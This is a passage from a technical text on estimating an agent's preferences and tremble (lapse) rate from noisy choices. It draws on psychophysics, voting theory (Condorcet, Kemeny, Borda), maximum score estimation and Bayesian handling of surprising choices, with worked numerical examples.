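so these choices reveal only the product (1−ε)β. For example, let one agent have a β of 1 and no trembles, and another a β of 1.25 and an ε of 0.20. At a utility difference of 0.4, the first takes the better option 59.9% of the time and the second 59.8%. It would take nearly two million choices to notice. At a difference of 8, the figures are 99.97% and 90.0%, and a few dozen choices are enough.

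Psychophysicists have used easy questions this way for decades. They study how well people detect faint stimuli, for instance by asking which of two intervals contained a flash. A psychometric function relates the proportion of correct answers to the strength of the stimulus, which corresponds to the utility difference here. People sometimes blink or lose concentration, so their performance levels off below 100%. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the same rule as above, with the curve leveling off at 97.5% when the lapse rate is 5%. It also recommends catch trials, in which the stimulus is strong enough that an attentive person would nearly always answer correctly.

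A small number of catch trials gives only a rough estimate. Most participants in *Psychophysics with children* made no errors in 16 catch trials, and those who erred generally did so once or twice. Each error raises the estimated lapse rate by 12.5 percentage points. Even a perfect score is consistent with an ε of up to about 0.34 at the usual 95% level, though this limit falls to about 0.06 after a hundred perfect answers. Larger choice sets help a little, since a tremble over ten options misses the one good option nine times in ten instead of half the time.

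The observer must also make sure that the easy choices are easy enough. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that errors on the easiest stimuli may come from poor perception or too narrow a range of stimuli, so it counts as lapses only the errors that remain where the curve has flattened out. Likewise, in a preference experiment with a gap of 4, an agent with an ε of 0.02 takes the worse option 2.8% of the time, and an observer who blamed every error on trembles would estimate ε at 0.055. The observer can guard against this by widening the gap further and checking that the error rate doesn't change. The paper's curve also has a separate lapse rate for each of the two responses, which makes it possible to check whether lapses fall evenly on both.

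### Hard choices reveal the sizes

The questions that are useful for estimating ε therefore provide little information about the sizes of the gaps. An agent that takes ten dollars over nothing 95% of the time would take twenty dollars over nothing just as often. To learn how much the agent values things, the observer needs choices that the agent finds difficult.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove a related result for decision makers who never choose at random. Their running example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has loss c, and missing a heart attack has loss 1−c. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she starts treating at 10%, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad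 as an unnecessary treatment.

We assume the observer knows the probabilities and finds c by finding where the doctor's decisions switch. The number of decisions required is proportional to 1/(p·w), where w is the desired precision and p is the density of cases near the threshold. If every patient either certainly has a heart attack or certainly doesn't, p is zero. The doctor then always makes the right decision, and any c between 0 and 1 would fit those decisions.

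This design would still work if the doctor trembled. She would treat a fraction ε/2 of the patients below her threshold and 1−ε/2 of those above it, but the jump in her treatment rate would still be at c. We could estimate ε from the clear cases on either side and her preference from the uncertain ones.

Laidlaw and Russell also allow the doctor to be systematically imperfect, choosing the best rule from a restricted set, such as rules that ignore part of the medical record. If the observer knows the restriction, c remains identifiable with enough uncertain cases. If the observer knows only a family of possible restrictions, the proof needs a further smoothness condition. With no limits on the possible planning biases, the observer can't separate bias from preference using behaviour.

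### Three linked pairs

Often the observer doesn't know in advance which differences are large. The observer can then identify ε from choices between three items, A, B and C, offered in all three pairs. Under softmax, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Trembles pull all the log-odds towards zero, and they pull the widest gap most. If the true gaps are 2, 2 and 4 and ε is 0.10, the raw log-odds are 1.68, 1.68 and 2.65. The first two add up to 3.36, and the third falls 0.71 short of that because of the tremble.

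The three frequencies even give ε in closed form. Let m be the margin in a pair, meaning the probability of choosing the better item minus the probability of choosing the worse one. Under the mixture, m = (1−ε)·tanh(gap/2). The addition rule for the hyperbolic tangent eliminates the gaps and leaves

(1−ε)² = m(AB)·m(BC)·m(AC) / [m(AB) + m(BC) − m(AC)]

In the example of 84, 84 and 93 choices in 100, the margins are 0.68, 0.68 and 0.86. The right-hand side is 0.795 and its square root is 0.892, so ε is 0.108, the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate.

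The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the agent had taken A over C 95 times instead of 93, ε would have been 0.05. At 91 it would have been 0.16, and at 97 the right-hand side of the formula would exceed one, so no tremble probability would fit exactly. With true gaps of 2, 2 and 4 and an ε of 0.10, the expected shortfall reaches two standard errors after about 250 choices from each pair. With gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, that takes more than 400,000 choices from each pair, because all three pairs then lie on the nearly straight part of the curve, where the choice probabilities depend almost entirely on the product (1−ε)β.

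This design also assumes that the noise is logistic. Under a probit model without trembles, the log-odds of the widest pair exceed the sum of the other two. If a probit agent's utility differences are 1, 1 and 2 standard deviations of its noise, and it trembles on just under 4% of its choices, its log-odds add up exactly. An observer using the formula would then conclude that it never trembles. Estimating the tremble rate from the ceiling on easy choices avoids this problem, because any sensible noise curve reaches the same ceiling.

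### Choice sets of different sizes

Trembles break softmax's constant ratios between choice probabilities, so the observer can also estimate ε by offering the same two options in choice sets of different sizes. A pair {A, C} and a triple {A, B, C} together give three independent frequencies for three unknowns.

With the gaps and ε of the last example, A is 14.1 times as probable as C in the pair and 17.1 times as probable in the triple. Detecting such a small change at two standard errors requires about 4,200 choices from each set. A larger set containing A and nine options as poor as C raises the ratio to 32.4, and about 340 choices from each set are then enough.

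The ratio can also change for reasons other than a tremble. Near-duplicate options, such as the red and blue buses, break the constant ratios, and a long menu may make an agent more careless than a short one. This design is therefore safer alongside easy choices than in place of them.

### Recognising weak identification

No design can separate the tremble rate from the softmax noise if the agent always trembles or values all the options equally, since it then chooses uniformly. The three linked pairs also fail when two of the items are equally good. If B and C tie, for example, the closed-form expression becomes zero divided by zero, and the comparison of A with C repeats the comparison of A with B.

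Real data are rarely at these extremes, but they may be close enough that a fitting program reports an estimate of ε with almost nothing behind it. A profile likelihood makes this visible by plotting the best log-likelihood at each fixed value of ε. For the single pair with 97 choices of A, the profile is perfectly flat from 0 to 0.06 and falls by 1.92, the usual limit for a 95% interval, only at 0.15. The three linked pairs give a profile with a peak, but a shallow one:

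| ε fixed at | Refitted gap between neighbours | Log-likelihood below its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.27 |
| 0.108 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.26 | 3.3 | 1.93 |

If the observer adds 100 easy choices and the agent gets five of them wrong, the interval for ε shrinks from 0–0.26 to about 0.04–0.19, and the interval for the gap between neighbours from 1.5–3.3 to about 1.7–2.5.

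Adding choices helps much less to separate the tremble rate from the softmax noise if none of them are easy enough to bring accuracy near its ceiling. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to a program for fitting psychometric functions, simulates 3,000 answers from an observer who never lapses. Even the strongest stimulus produces only about 85% correct answers, so none of the data come from near the ceiling. The best fit puts the ceiling at 93.4%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.13, and compensates by making the curve too steep. Refitting with the ceiling fixed at 100% and at 90% gives curves that are virtually identical over the tested range and separate only beyond it. After 3,000 answers, the posterior distribution of the lapse rate is only slightly narrower than the prior.

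In the same example, setting each parameter to its own most probable value gives a curve that visibly misses the data, because the parameters are strongly correlated and that combination is improbable. An observer reporting utilities and ε from a Bayesian fit should therefore take them from the same posterior draw or from the maximum of the joint posterior.

### What happens when ε is fixed at the wrong value

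Many observers avoid the problem by fixing ε in advance, most often at zero. This makes the fit stable, but it moves the error into the utilities. If the true gaps are again 2, 2 and 4 and the true ε is 0.10, unlimited data from the three pairs lead to these estimates:

| ε fixed at | Estimated gap between neighbours (true value 2.00) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.15 | 2.28 |
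| 0.20 | 2.65 |

Setting the tremble rate too low shrinks the estimated utility gaps between options, and setting it too high exaggerates them. Economists see the same trade-off in models of laboratory choices, where adding a tremble reduces the estimated Fechner noise.

*The psychometric function* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) shows that a single slip can distort the estimated slope of the curve if the lapse rate is fixed at zero. In its example, a hypothetical observer answers 300 questions at six stimulus strengths, but blinks on the last question, at the highest strength, and guesses wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, this one answer cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. With the lapse rate free to vary, the estimate is 1.062. In the softmax-plus-tremble model, the slope corresponds to β when the utilities are known, and to the sizes of the utility gaps when they aren't.

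They then simulated experiments with 120 to 960 answers, seven ways of spacing the stimuli, and various true lapse rates. Their lapse rate is the drop in the ceiling, which equals ε/2, so the values they tried correspond to an ε between 0 and 0.10. When they fixed the rate at zero, they underestimated the slope by up to 30%, and the bias was largest when some stimuli were easy. Collecting more answers shrank the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so the true value often fell outside the 95% interval.

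Fixing the rate at a small positive number didn't solve the problem either, because the estimates were unbiased only if the true ε was within about 0.02 of the assumed one. In Wichmann's experiments, the fitted values for a single person, expressed as ε, ranged from 0 to 0.10, which is too wide for any one fixed value to cover.

### Estimating ε and giving it a prior

Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the lapse rate but restricting it to a narrow range, with ε at most 0.12. In their simulations, this made the slope estimate essentially unbiased with 480 or more answers. The estimate of the lapse rate itself remained poor, because lapses are rare and most can't be distinguished from ordinary errors. That is acceptable for their purposes, since they study perception and treat the lapse rate as a nuisance parameter. It is also acceptable for an observer who wants only the utilities, but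 an observer who wants to know how often an agent slips needs a better estimate.

Their result has only partly held up. Nicolaas Prins repeated the simulations in 2012 and confirmed that assuming no lapses biases the estimates, but he also found substantial bias when he let the lapse rate vary as they suggest. He reports in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* that the bias was especially large under adaptive methods, which choose each stimulus based on earlier answers. These methods concentrate on difficult stimuli and so collect little information about the ceiling. An observer who always asks an agent about its closest comparisons should expect the same problem. On this evidence, letting ε vary is better than fixing it at zero but doesn't make up for a lack of easy questions.

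Prins's remedy is an adaptive method that tracks uncertainty about all the parameters but chooses stimuli only to reduce uncertainty about the ones of interest. It uses an easy trial only when a better estimate of the lapse rate would sharpen the estimate of the threshold or slope. A version for preferences would track ε and the utilities together and choose each pair to reduce the expected uncertainty about the utilities.

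Another remedy is to estimate one lapse rate from several experiments. The Palamedes Toolbox guide suggests sharing it across all the conditions that one person completes, or using a hierarchical model so that other people's data inform each person's estimate. An observer could likewise fit one ε to an agent's choices among foods, films and gambles, with separate utilities for each domain. Assuming a constant ε is reasonable if slips don't depend on the options, but an agent that is more attentive when the stakes are high would violate that assumption.

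A prior is useful in all of these approaches, and it should fit the agent. The guide notes that animals, young children, experienced observers and undergraduates earning course credit need different priors. Wichmann and Hill's upper limit suits trained observers, for whom they regard a higher rate as a sign that the experiment went wrong. It would be a poor choice for people clicking through a long online survey. *Categorical phoneme labeling in children with dyslexia*, a study of how children classify speech sounds, warns that a prior on the ceiling and floor can bias the slope if it is too broad or too narrow. The study used cross-validation to choose its prior, fitting the model to part of the data under each candidate and keeping the one that best predicted the rest.

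However, cross-validation does little to narrow the prior on ε if the data contain no easy choices, because a wide range of priors will predict the held-out answers almost equally well, just as the refitted Palamedes curves agreed wherever there were data. The observer should then report the utilities under several priors or ask the agent some easier questions.

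## Inferring a preference order by counting violations

An observer who needs only the preference order can let β go to infinity, so that the agent always takes its best option unless it trembles. The model's predictions then depend on the utilities only through their order, and fitting that order requires only counting violations. A violation is a choice of an option that the candidate order ranks below another available one.

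### What a violation costs

Between two options, the agent now takes the better one with probability 1−ε/2 and the worse one with probability ε/2. If an order has V violations in N pairwise choices, its log-likelihood is

N ln(1−ε/2) − cV, where c = ln[(1−ε/2)/(ε/2)].

The first term is the same for every order, so each violation lowers an order's log-likelihood by c, which is positive whenever ε is below one. If ε is the same for every choice and lies between zero and one, the most likely order is therefore the one with the fewest violations, whatever the exact value of ε. If ε is zero, a single violation rules an order out.

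The observer can thus find the best order without estimating ε, but needs ε to judge how far to trust that order. Each violation lowers an order's log-likelihood by 2.94 when ε is 0.1, but by only 1.10 when ε is 0.5.

### A cycle in the choices

Suppose an agent makes ten choices from each pair of A, B and C. It chooses A over B 8 times, B over C 7 times and C over A 6 times. The majorities form a cycle, so every order contradicts at least one of them. The order ABC has 11 violations: 2 from the first pair, 3 from the second and 6 from the third. The table gives the count for all six orders and their posterior probabilities, assuming equal prior probabilities.

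| Order | Violations | Posterior, ε = 0.1 | Posterior, ε = 0.5 | Posterior, ε = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 11 | 0.997 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| CAB | 13 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| ACB | 15 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| BCA | 15 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| BAC | 17 | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| CBA | 19 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

ABC is the most probable order in every column, but the observer's confidence in it falls from near certainty to less than two-thirds. The last column uses the value of ε that fits ABC best. Since 11 of the 30 choices violate ABC and only half of all trembles produce a violation, that value is 22/30, or about 0.73.

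The posterior of 0.997 for ABC is misleading because it compares ABC only with the other five orders, all of which fit worse. If ε is 0.1, the observer should expect one or two violations in 30 choices, and 11 or more would occur in about one in nine million such records. An observer who knows nothing about ε could instead average over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely beforehand, which lowers the posterior for ABC to 0.51.

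We can be more confident about part of the order than about the whole order. At an ε of 0.73, the two orders that put A first have a combined probability of 0.69, and the three that put A above B have a combined probability of 0.90.

### Kemeny's rule and the Mallows model

The same rule appears in voting theory. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet assumed that there is a correct ranking and that each voter judges any pair correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits him with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking, which is to pick the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. John Kemeny proposed the same criterion in 1959 for aggregating rankings, and it now bears his name. Here, one agent's repeated choices take the place of the votes, and p is 1−ε/2.

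With three options, the rule resolves a cycle by dropping the smallest majority. In the example this is C's 6–4 majority over A, and dropping it leaves the order ABC. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, works through a cycle of Condorcet's with 60 voters, where a beats b 33–27, b beats c 42–18 and c beats a 35–25. The smallest majority is a's over b, so the most likely order is b, c, a.

The Mallows model applies when each voter, or one agent on each occasion, gives a complete ranking instead of choosing pair by pair. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the true ranking and φ is between 0 and 1. *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij, 2026) gives the conversion φ = (1−p)/p, which is ε/(2−ε) in the present notation, or 1/19 when ε is 0.1. The most likely true ranking is again the one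 with the fewest total disagreements.

The two models differ in whether a single set of answers can contain a cycle. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, point out that discarding every set of independent noisy comparisons that contains a cycle gives the Mallows model. For three options and an ε of 0.1, this discards fewer than 5% of the sets. With many options it discards nearly all of them, so an observer shouldn't treat a long list of separate pairwise choices as if the agent had written out a ranking.

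### Why the search becomes hard

Three options have six possible orders, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have more than 10^18. Sensible-looking shortcuts can miss the order with the fewest violations. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with four options and 25 voters, in which the majorities contain three cycles. One shortcut is to reverse majorities, starting with the weakest, until no cycle remains. This reverses b's 13–12 win over a and then d's 14–11 win over b, giving the order a, b, c, d, with 61 violations. But all three cycles include d's win over b, so reversing only that win removes them and gives the order b, a, c, d, with 60 violations.

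One reversal may break several cycles, so the observer can't deal with the cycles one at a time. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. The task is to find the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that can be deleted from a network to leave no cycles. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every input, and most computer scientists don't expect to find one.

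In practice the search is often manageable. The observer can write it as an integer programme, with a variable for each ordered pair that equals 1 if the first option ranks above the second. The constraints require that exactly one option in each pair ranks above the other and that no three options form a cycle. Fifty options need 2,450 variables, and Procaccia and colleagues report that good solvers can handle thousands.

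Finding the order with the fewest violations is also easier than in the worst case when the records come from a noisy ranking. Braverman and Mossel studied an observer who sees one noisy answer for each pair and can't ask again. They give an algorithm that almost always finds this order in polynomial time, though the running time grows steeply as the answers approach coin tosses. They also prove that, with high probability, the order places every item close to its true position, off by at most a constant multiple of the logarithm of the number of items.

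An observer who can repeat questions may avoid the search by running an ordinary sorting procedure and settling each comparison by majority. Merge sort needs at most 69 of the 190 possible comparisons to sort twenty options. Asking each question seven times takes at most 483 choices, and when ε is 0.1, the chance that at least one majority is wrong is below 1.5%.

### Larger choice sets

With n options in the choice set, the agent takes the best with probability 1−ε+ε/n and each of the others with probability ε/n. A violation then costs

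ln[1 + n(1−ε)/ε]

whether the agent took the second-best option or the worst. At an ε of 0.1 the cost is 2.94 for two options and 4.51 for ten. It rises with the size of the set because a tremble over ten options lands on any particular one only a tenth of the time, so a slip is a less plausible explanation of that choice.

When set sizes vary, the observer must add up penalties for violations instead of counting them, and ε can affect which order the observer infers. Suppose A and B are clearly the agent's two favourites and only their order is in doubt. The agent has chosen B over A in three pairwise choices, but has chosen A from two sets of ten that contained B. Ranking A first makes the three pairwise choices violations, while ranking B first makes the other two violations.

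| ε | Cost of putting A first | Cost of putting B first | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.9 | 13.8 | 8 to 1 for B first |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 1.2 to 1 for A first |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 to 1 for A first |

If trembles are very rare, the number of violations matters most. As trembles become common, the weight of a violation in a set of ten approaches five times that of a violation in a pair. An observer whose record includes sets of different sizes should estimate the tremble probability ε along with the order, and check whether the best-fitting order changes over the plausible range of ε.

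The same reasoning applies when the tremble rate differs between occasions. Young (1994) gives the corresponding result for voters of unequal competence. Each vote gets a weight of ln[p/(1−p)], where p is the voter's probability of being right, so a voter who is right 90% of the time counts for about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Those accuracies correspond to tremble rates ε of 0.2 and 0.8. One choice from an attentive session should therefore outweigh five from a session in which the agent mostly clicked at random.

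### Violations between close options

Counting treats all pairwise violations alike. With a finite β, a violation between close options lowers the log-likelihood less than one between distant options, because the agent could easily have misjudged which of the close options was better. When β is 1 and ε is 0.1, a violation lowers the log-likelihood by 0.45 for a utility gap of 0.5 and by 2.65 for a gap of 4, so five violations between the close options lower it less than one between the distant ones.

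This can change the inferred order. If the agent faces every pair equally often, softmax alone ranks the options by their total number of wins. In the cyclic example, A wins 12 of its 20 choices and B and C win 9 each, so softmax leaves B and C tied, although the agent took B over C 7 times in 10. In Condorcet's example, b has 69 wins, a has 58 and c has 53, so softmax gives b, a, c, whereas counting gives b, c, a. Counting puts c above a because c won their direct contest, but c lost so heavily to b that it has fewer total wins than a.

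Ranking by total wins is also a voting rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. Young (1988) notes that Borda's rule sometimes identifies the single best option more accurately than Condorcet's majority criterion does. This happens, for example, when ε is close to one, because the probability that an option is the best then depends almost entirely on its total wins, even if the agent's only errors are trembles.

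Counting violations is better when the observer wants only the order and the errors seem unrelated to value. A finite β is better when many of the options are close in value, and necessary when the observer wants the sizes of the gaps. The choices may help the observer decide, because if all errors are trembles, the agent should err about as often on distant pairs as on neighbouring ones. The agent that split its choices 84–16 on each neighbouring pair and 93–7 on the distant pair erred less than half as often on the distant one. Counting gives the same order as the full mixture, A, B, C, with 39 violations in 300 choices, but its log-likelihood is 2.6 lower. People differ in which kind of error dominates, so an observer of several agents should check each one.

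### Maximum score estimation

Counting violations can also be justified without a constant tremble rate. In 1975 the econometrician Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator for choices between options with known features, such as price and speed. It treats utility as a weighted sum of the features and picks the weights that correctly predict the most choices. Carbone and Hey point out that fitting a theory of preference with a constant error rate also amounts to maximising the number of correct predictions. That number changes in jumps as the weights vary, so standard optimisers fail. Carbone and Hey used simulated annealing, a partly random search that isn't certain to find the maximum.

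Manski's estimator doesn't require a particular distribution of errors. As *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the model, the error in comparing two options must have a median of zero given their features, but may otherwise depend on them. The agent therefore takes the better option more than half the time, by a margin that can differ from pair to pair. Trembles, softmax errors and probit errors all meet this condition. If the error rate varies between pairs, the order with the fewest violations may not be the most likely one in a small record, but with enough choices from every pair it will still be the true order.

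Assuming so little slows learning about the weights when features vary continuously. The estimation error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving it takes eight times as many choices, compared with four times for softmax. The ordinary bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data, also gives invalid results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise both problems in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*.

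To address this, Joel Horowitz replaced the jumps with a smooth curve. In *The ET Interview* (2024), he explains that the smoothed estimator converges faster and has a normal distribution in large samples, but needs stronger assumptions. The curve must also become steeper as data accumulate, because a curve of fixed steepness generally gives wrong answers even with unlimited data.

Liu and colleagues identify an exception. They give sufficient conditions for a fixed smooth curve, such as the logistic one in an ordinary softmax fit, to recover the correct weights up to a common scale even if the noise isn't logistic. The conditions are that the choice probability depends on the features only through utility, and that the way the features vary together meets a restriction, which jointly normal features satisfy. An observer who can choose which options to offer could try to pick ones that meet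 the second condition.

If the agent is indifferent between B and C, chance decides which one gets the majority in any sample. With an odd number of choices, counting therefore always reports a strict preference, and more data never settles which one. In *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026) prove a general version of this result for discrete features, such as education levels. Under indifference, the maximum score estimate can keep jumping at random between several regions of possible weights.

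They refit the model to many smaller resamples and keep the weights that lie within or on the edge of the estimated region in more than a chosen share (above one half) of them. In the example, B is estimated to be at least as good as C in about half the resamples, and C at least as good as B in the rest. Only equality is consistent with both, so the procedure correctly reports a tie.

### When the cycle persists

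The cycle in the 30 choices could easily be due to chance. If ABC is the true order and the agent errs on each choice with probability 11/30, there is about a 12% chance that it will choose C over A at least 6 times in 10. But if the observer collects a thousand choices from each pair and the proportions stay at 80%, 70% and 60%, no utilities can produce this pattern at any β or any ε below one, because in the model the agent always chooses the better option in a pair more often than the other.

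Comparing the predicted and observed frequencies for each pair reveals the problem. The fitted model predicts that the agent will take A over C 63% of the time, but the agent does so 40% of the time. The fit alone doesn't reveal this mismatch. It still returns ABC, with an ε of 0.73, and the posterior for ABC is now practically 1 because ABC has 200 fewer violations than the next-best order.

The analyst should then doubt that the agent has one fixed preference order. The record may combine different people, or one person whose tastes changed. An agent that acts on the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, without making any errors. Splitting the record by person or by date may remove the cycle.

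But no mixture of orders can explain this particular cycle. Any one order agrees with at most two of its three links, so under a mixture the three proportions can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.1. Trembles would only bring the total closer to 1.5. The value of an option must therefore depend on what the agent compares it with. Regret theory, one of the theories Carbone and Hey fitted, allows this because it evaluates each gamble against the alternative instead of giving it a value of its own. A simpler possibility is that the observer has described the options wrongly, and the C that the agent saw next to A differed from the C it saw next to B.

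## Choices that the inferred preferences rule out

An agent sometimes makes a choice that its inferred preferences rule out. Suppose a canteen offers the same five dishes for months: pasta, soup at £4, the same soup from another counter at £6, beetroot salad and beef. An observer watches a woman choose her lunch there over that time and concludes that she is a vegetarian. Then one day she takes the beef. The observer may have misjudged her preferences, she may have picked up the wrong plate, or the canteen may have run out of everything else.

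The tremble lets the observer keep the inferred preferences and treat the choice of beef as a slip. This helps if it was one, but it can also lead the observer to dismiss good evidence that the inferred preferences are wrong.

### Four kinds of ruled-out choice

An option is dominated if another available option is better under every utility function the observer considers possible. No sensible preference favours the £6 soup over the same soup at £4, so an agent that maximises utility will never buy the £6 one, even if its tastes change from day to day. People do occasionally choose dominated options; laboratory subjects took a dominated gamble in 13 of 920 decisions. Softmax makes no special allowance for dominance, because its choice probabilities depend only on the differences in utility between options. If the more expensive soup cost £4.01, softmax would predict an almost even split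 between the two.

The observer's hypothesis may also rule out an option entirely, either through a hard constraint such as "she never eats meat" or through an infinite β, which makes every option but the best impossible.

With a finite β, softmax gives every option a nonzero probability, but that probability can be tiny. If the woman hates beetroot and the gap between pasta and the salad is 10, softmax predicts that she will take the salad less than once in 22,000 lunches.

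Finally, she may do something that isn't on the observer's list, such as buying a sandwich across the street. The tremble doesn't help here, because it spreads ε over the listed options only. With five options and an ε of 0.05, the probabilities are:

| Choice | Without a tremble | With a tremble |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated option, maximising agent | 0 | 0.01 |
| Option barred by a constraint or an infinite β | 0 | 0.01 |
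| Option 10 below the best under softmax | below 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Action missing from the choice set | 0 | 0 |

### What a single zero does

Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the observed choices, so a single zero makes the product zero, and no later choice can raise it. Suppose the woman eats a thousand meatless lunches and one with beef. Without a tremble, the vegetarian hypothesis ends up with probability zero. The hypothesis that she picks dishes at random gives the same record a probability of 5^−1001, which is tiny but above zero, so it ends up more probable than the vegetarian hypothesis.

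With the tremble, the vegetarian hypothesis can recover from a beef lunch. It gives beef a probability of 1%, while a rival hypothesis gives it 10%, so one beef lunch multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by 10. Each meatless lunch then multiplies those odds by 0.90/0.99, so about 24 of them cancel the effect of the beef.

If an observed action is missing from the choice set, every hypothesis gives it probability zero, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. If only some hypotheses include the action, they receive all the posterior probability, however badly they predict everything else.

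A prior probability of zero causes a similar problem. Wichmann and Hill give every lapse rate above 0.06 a prior probability of zero. Moving the rate from 0.06 to 0.0600001 then changes a term in the fit from zero to minus infinity, which they note would be catastrophic for some gradient-based search methods. Their own method backs away from the limit and tries another direction. Such a limit also prevents an observer from ever learning that an agent's lapse rate exceeds it.

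Rounding can give a rare choice a probability of zero. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a program that calculates the probability of B as one minus the probability of A gets exactly zero once the gap exceeds about 37. A single choice of B then makes the log-likelihood minus infinity. Adding a tremble prevents this too.

### The limit on the penalty

Under softmax alone, choosing the worse of two options lowers the log-likelihood by roughly the gap in utility between them. At a gap of 10, the log-probability of that choice is −10.0. With a tremble probability ε of 0.02, it levels off at about −4.6 as the gap widens. A ruled-out choice from the set S of listed options lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln(|S|/ε).

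This limit matters because ordinary choices carry little information when the gap is wide. Suppose the observer is comparing a gap of 10 with a gap of 3. Each choice of A favours the wider gap only slightly, because A is very likely under both. Under softmax alone, it takes about 143 choices of A to offset the evidence from one choice of B, compared with about 36 when ε is 0.02.

Wichmann and Hill attribute the imbalance to the form of the log-likelihood, in which the number of errors multiplies the logarithm of the predicted error probability. With no errors, this term is zero, however confident the prediction. After the first error, a confident prediction makes the term large and negative, so the fit has to make the prediction less confident. In their example of an observer who blinks on the last question, a lapse rate of only 0.014 (ε = 0.028) avoids the problem.

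### A slip's pull on the utilities

The tremble also reduces how strongly a surprising choice affects the estimated utilities. Let g be the utility of A minus the utility of B, and let q = 1/(1 + exp(g)) be the softmax probability of choosing B. As g increases, q falls at the rate q(1−q), so ln q falls at the rate 1−q. Under softmax alone, this rate is how strongly a choice of B pushes the estimate towards a narrower gap, and it approaches 1 as g grows.

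In the mixture, P(B) is (1−ε)q + ε/2, and its logarithm falls at the rate

(1−ε)·q(1−q) / P(B) = (1−r)(1−q)

where r is the tremble responsibility, (ε/2)/P(B). The tremble therefore multiplies the softmax pull by the probability that the choice was deliberate. As the gap grows, r approaches 1 and the pull fades to zero. With an ε of 0.02:

| Gap | Log-probability of B, softmax alone | Log-probability of B, mixture | Pull, softmax alone | Pull, mixture |
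|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 | −1.30 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 3 | −3.05 | −2.87 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 5 | −5.01 | −4.10 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| 7 | −7.00 | −4.52 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 10 | −10.00 | −4.60 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

The tremble responsibility rises from 0.037 at a gap of 1 to 0.996 at a gap of 10, where the choice has almost no effect on the estimated utilities. The effect is strongest at a gap of about 2.3, so a moderately surprising choice changes the estimate more than a very surprising one.

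Statisticians have the same problem when they fit a line to data with a few gross errors. In least squares, a point's pull grows in proportion to its distance from the line, so one mistyped number can tilt the whole line. Similarly, under probit noise without a tremble, the pull of a wrong choice grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Peter Huber's robust regression holds the pull constant beyond a certain distance, which resembles softmax alone. In other robust methods, such as John Tukey's biweight, the pull of a distant point drops back to zero. The mixture resembles these methods and shares their main drawback, which is that a fit can treat good data as outliers and settle on the wrong peak of the likelihood.

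Repeated choices of B still affect the inferred preferences, provided the observer holds ε fixed. At a gap of 10, each choice of A pushes the estimate towards a wider gap with a strength of only 0.000045, about a hundredth of the strength with which each choice of B pushes it towards a narrower one. The estimated gap therefore narrows if B makes up more than about 1% of the record. But if ε is free to vary, the fit can raise ε instead and leave the preferences unchanged.

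### When the tremble hides a preference

Suppose the observer sets ε at 0.05 and wants to know whether the woman is really a vegetarian. If she is, she should take the beef by mistake at 1% of lunches. The rival hypothesis is again that she eats beef 10% of the time. If she takes beef k times in 20 lunches, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival is

(0.10/0.01)^k · (0.90/0.99)^(20−k).

| Beef lunches in 20 | Likelihood ratio for the rival | Probability if she is a vegetarian | Probability under the rival |
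|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.016 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 198 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

One beef lunch is very weak evidence against the vegetarian hypothesis, but two are fairly strong evidence. If the observer initially thinks the hypothesis is nine times as probable as the rival hypothesis that the person eats beef 10% of the time, the odds are still 5.5 to 1 in its favour after one beef lunch but 2 to 1 against it after two. An observer who rejects the vegetarian hypothesis at the second beef lunch will wrongly reject it for 1.7% of vegetarians and wrongly keep it for 39% of people who eat beef 10% of the time.

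These ratios depend on ε. If ε were 0.005, a vegetarian would take the beef by mistake at only one lunch in a thousand, and one beef lunch in 20 would favour the rival by 14 to 1. An observer who sets ε too high will therefore treat choices as mistakes when they should have changed the inferred preferences.

The ratios also depend on how specific the rival hypothesis is. If the observer treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a beef eater, the ratios are 0.29 after one beef lunch, 3.0 after two and 50 after three. It takes more evidence to favor this vaguer hypothesis because it also includes people who eat beef nearly every day, who would almost never choose it just once or twice in 20 lunches.

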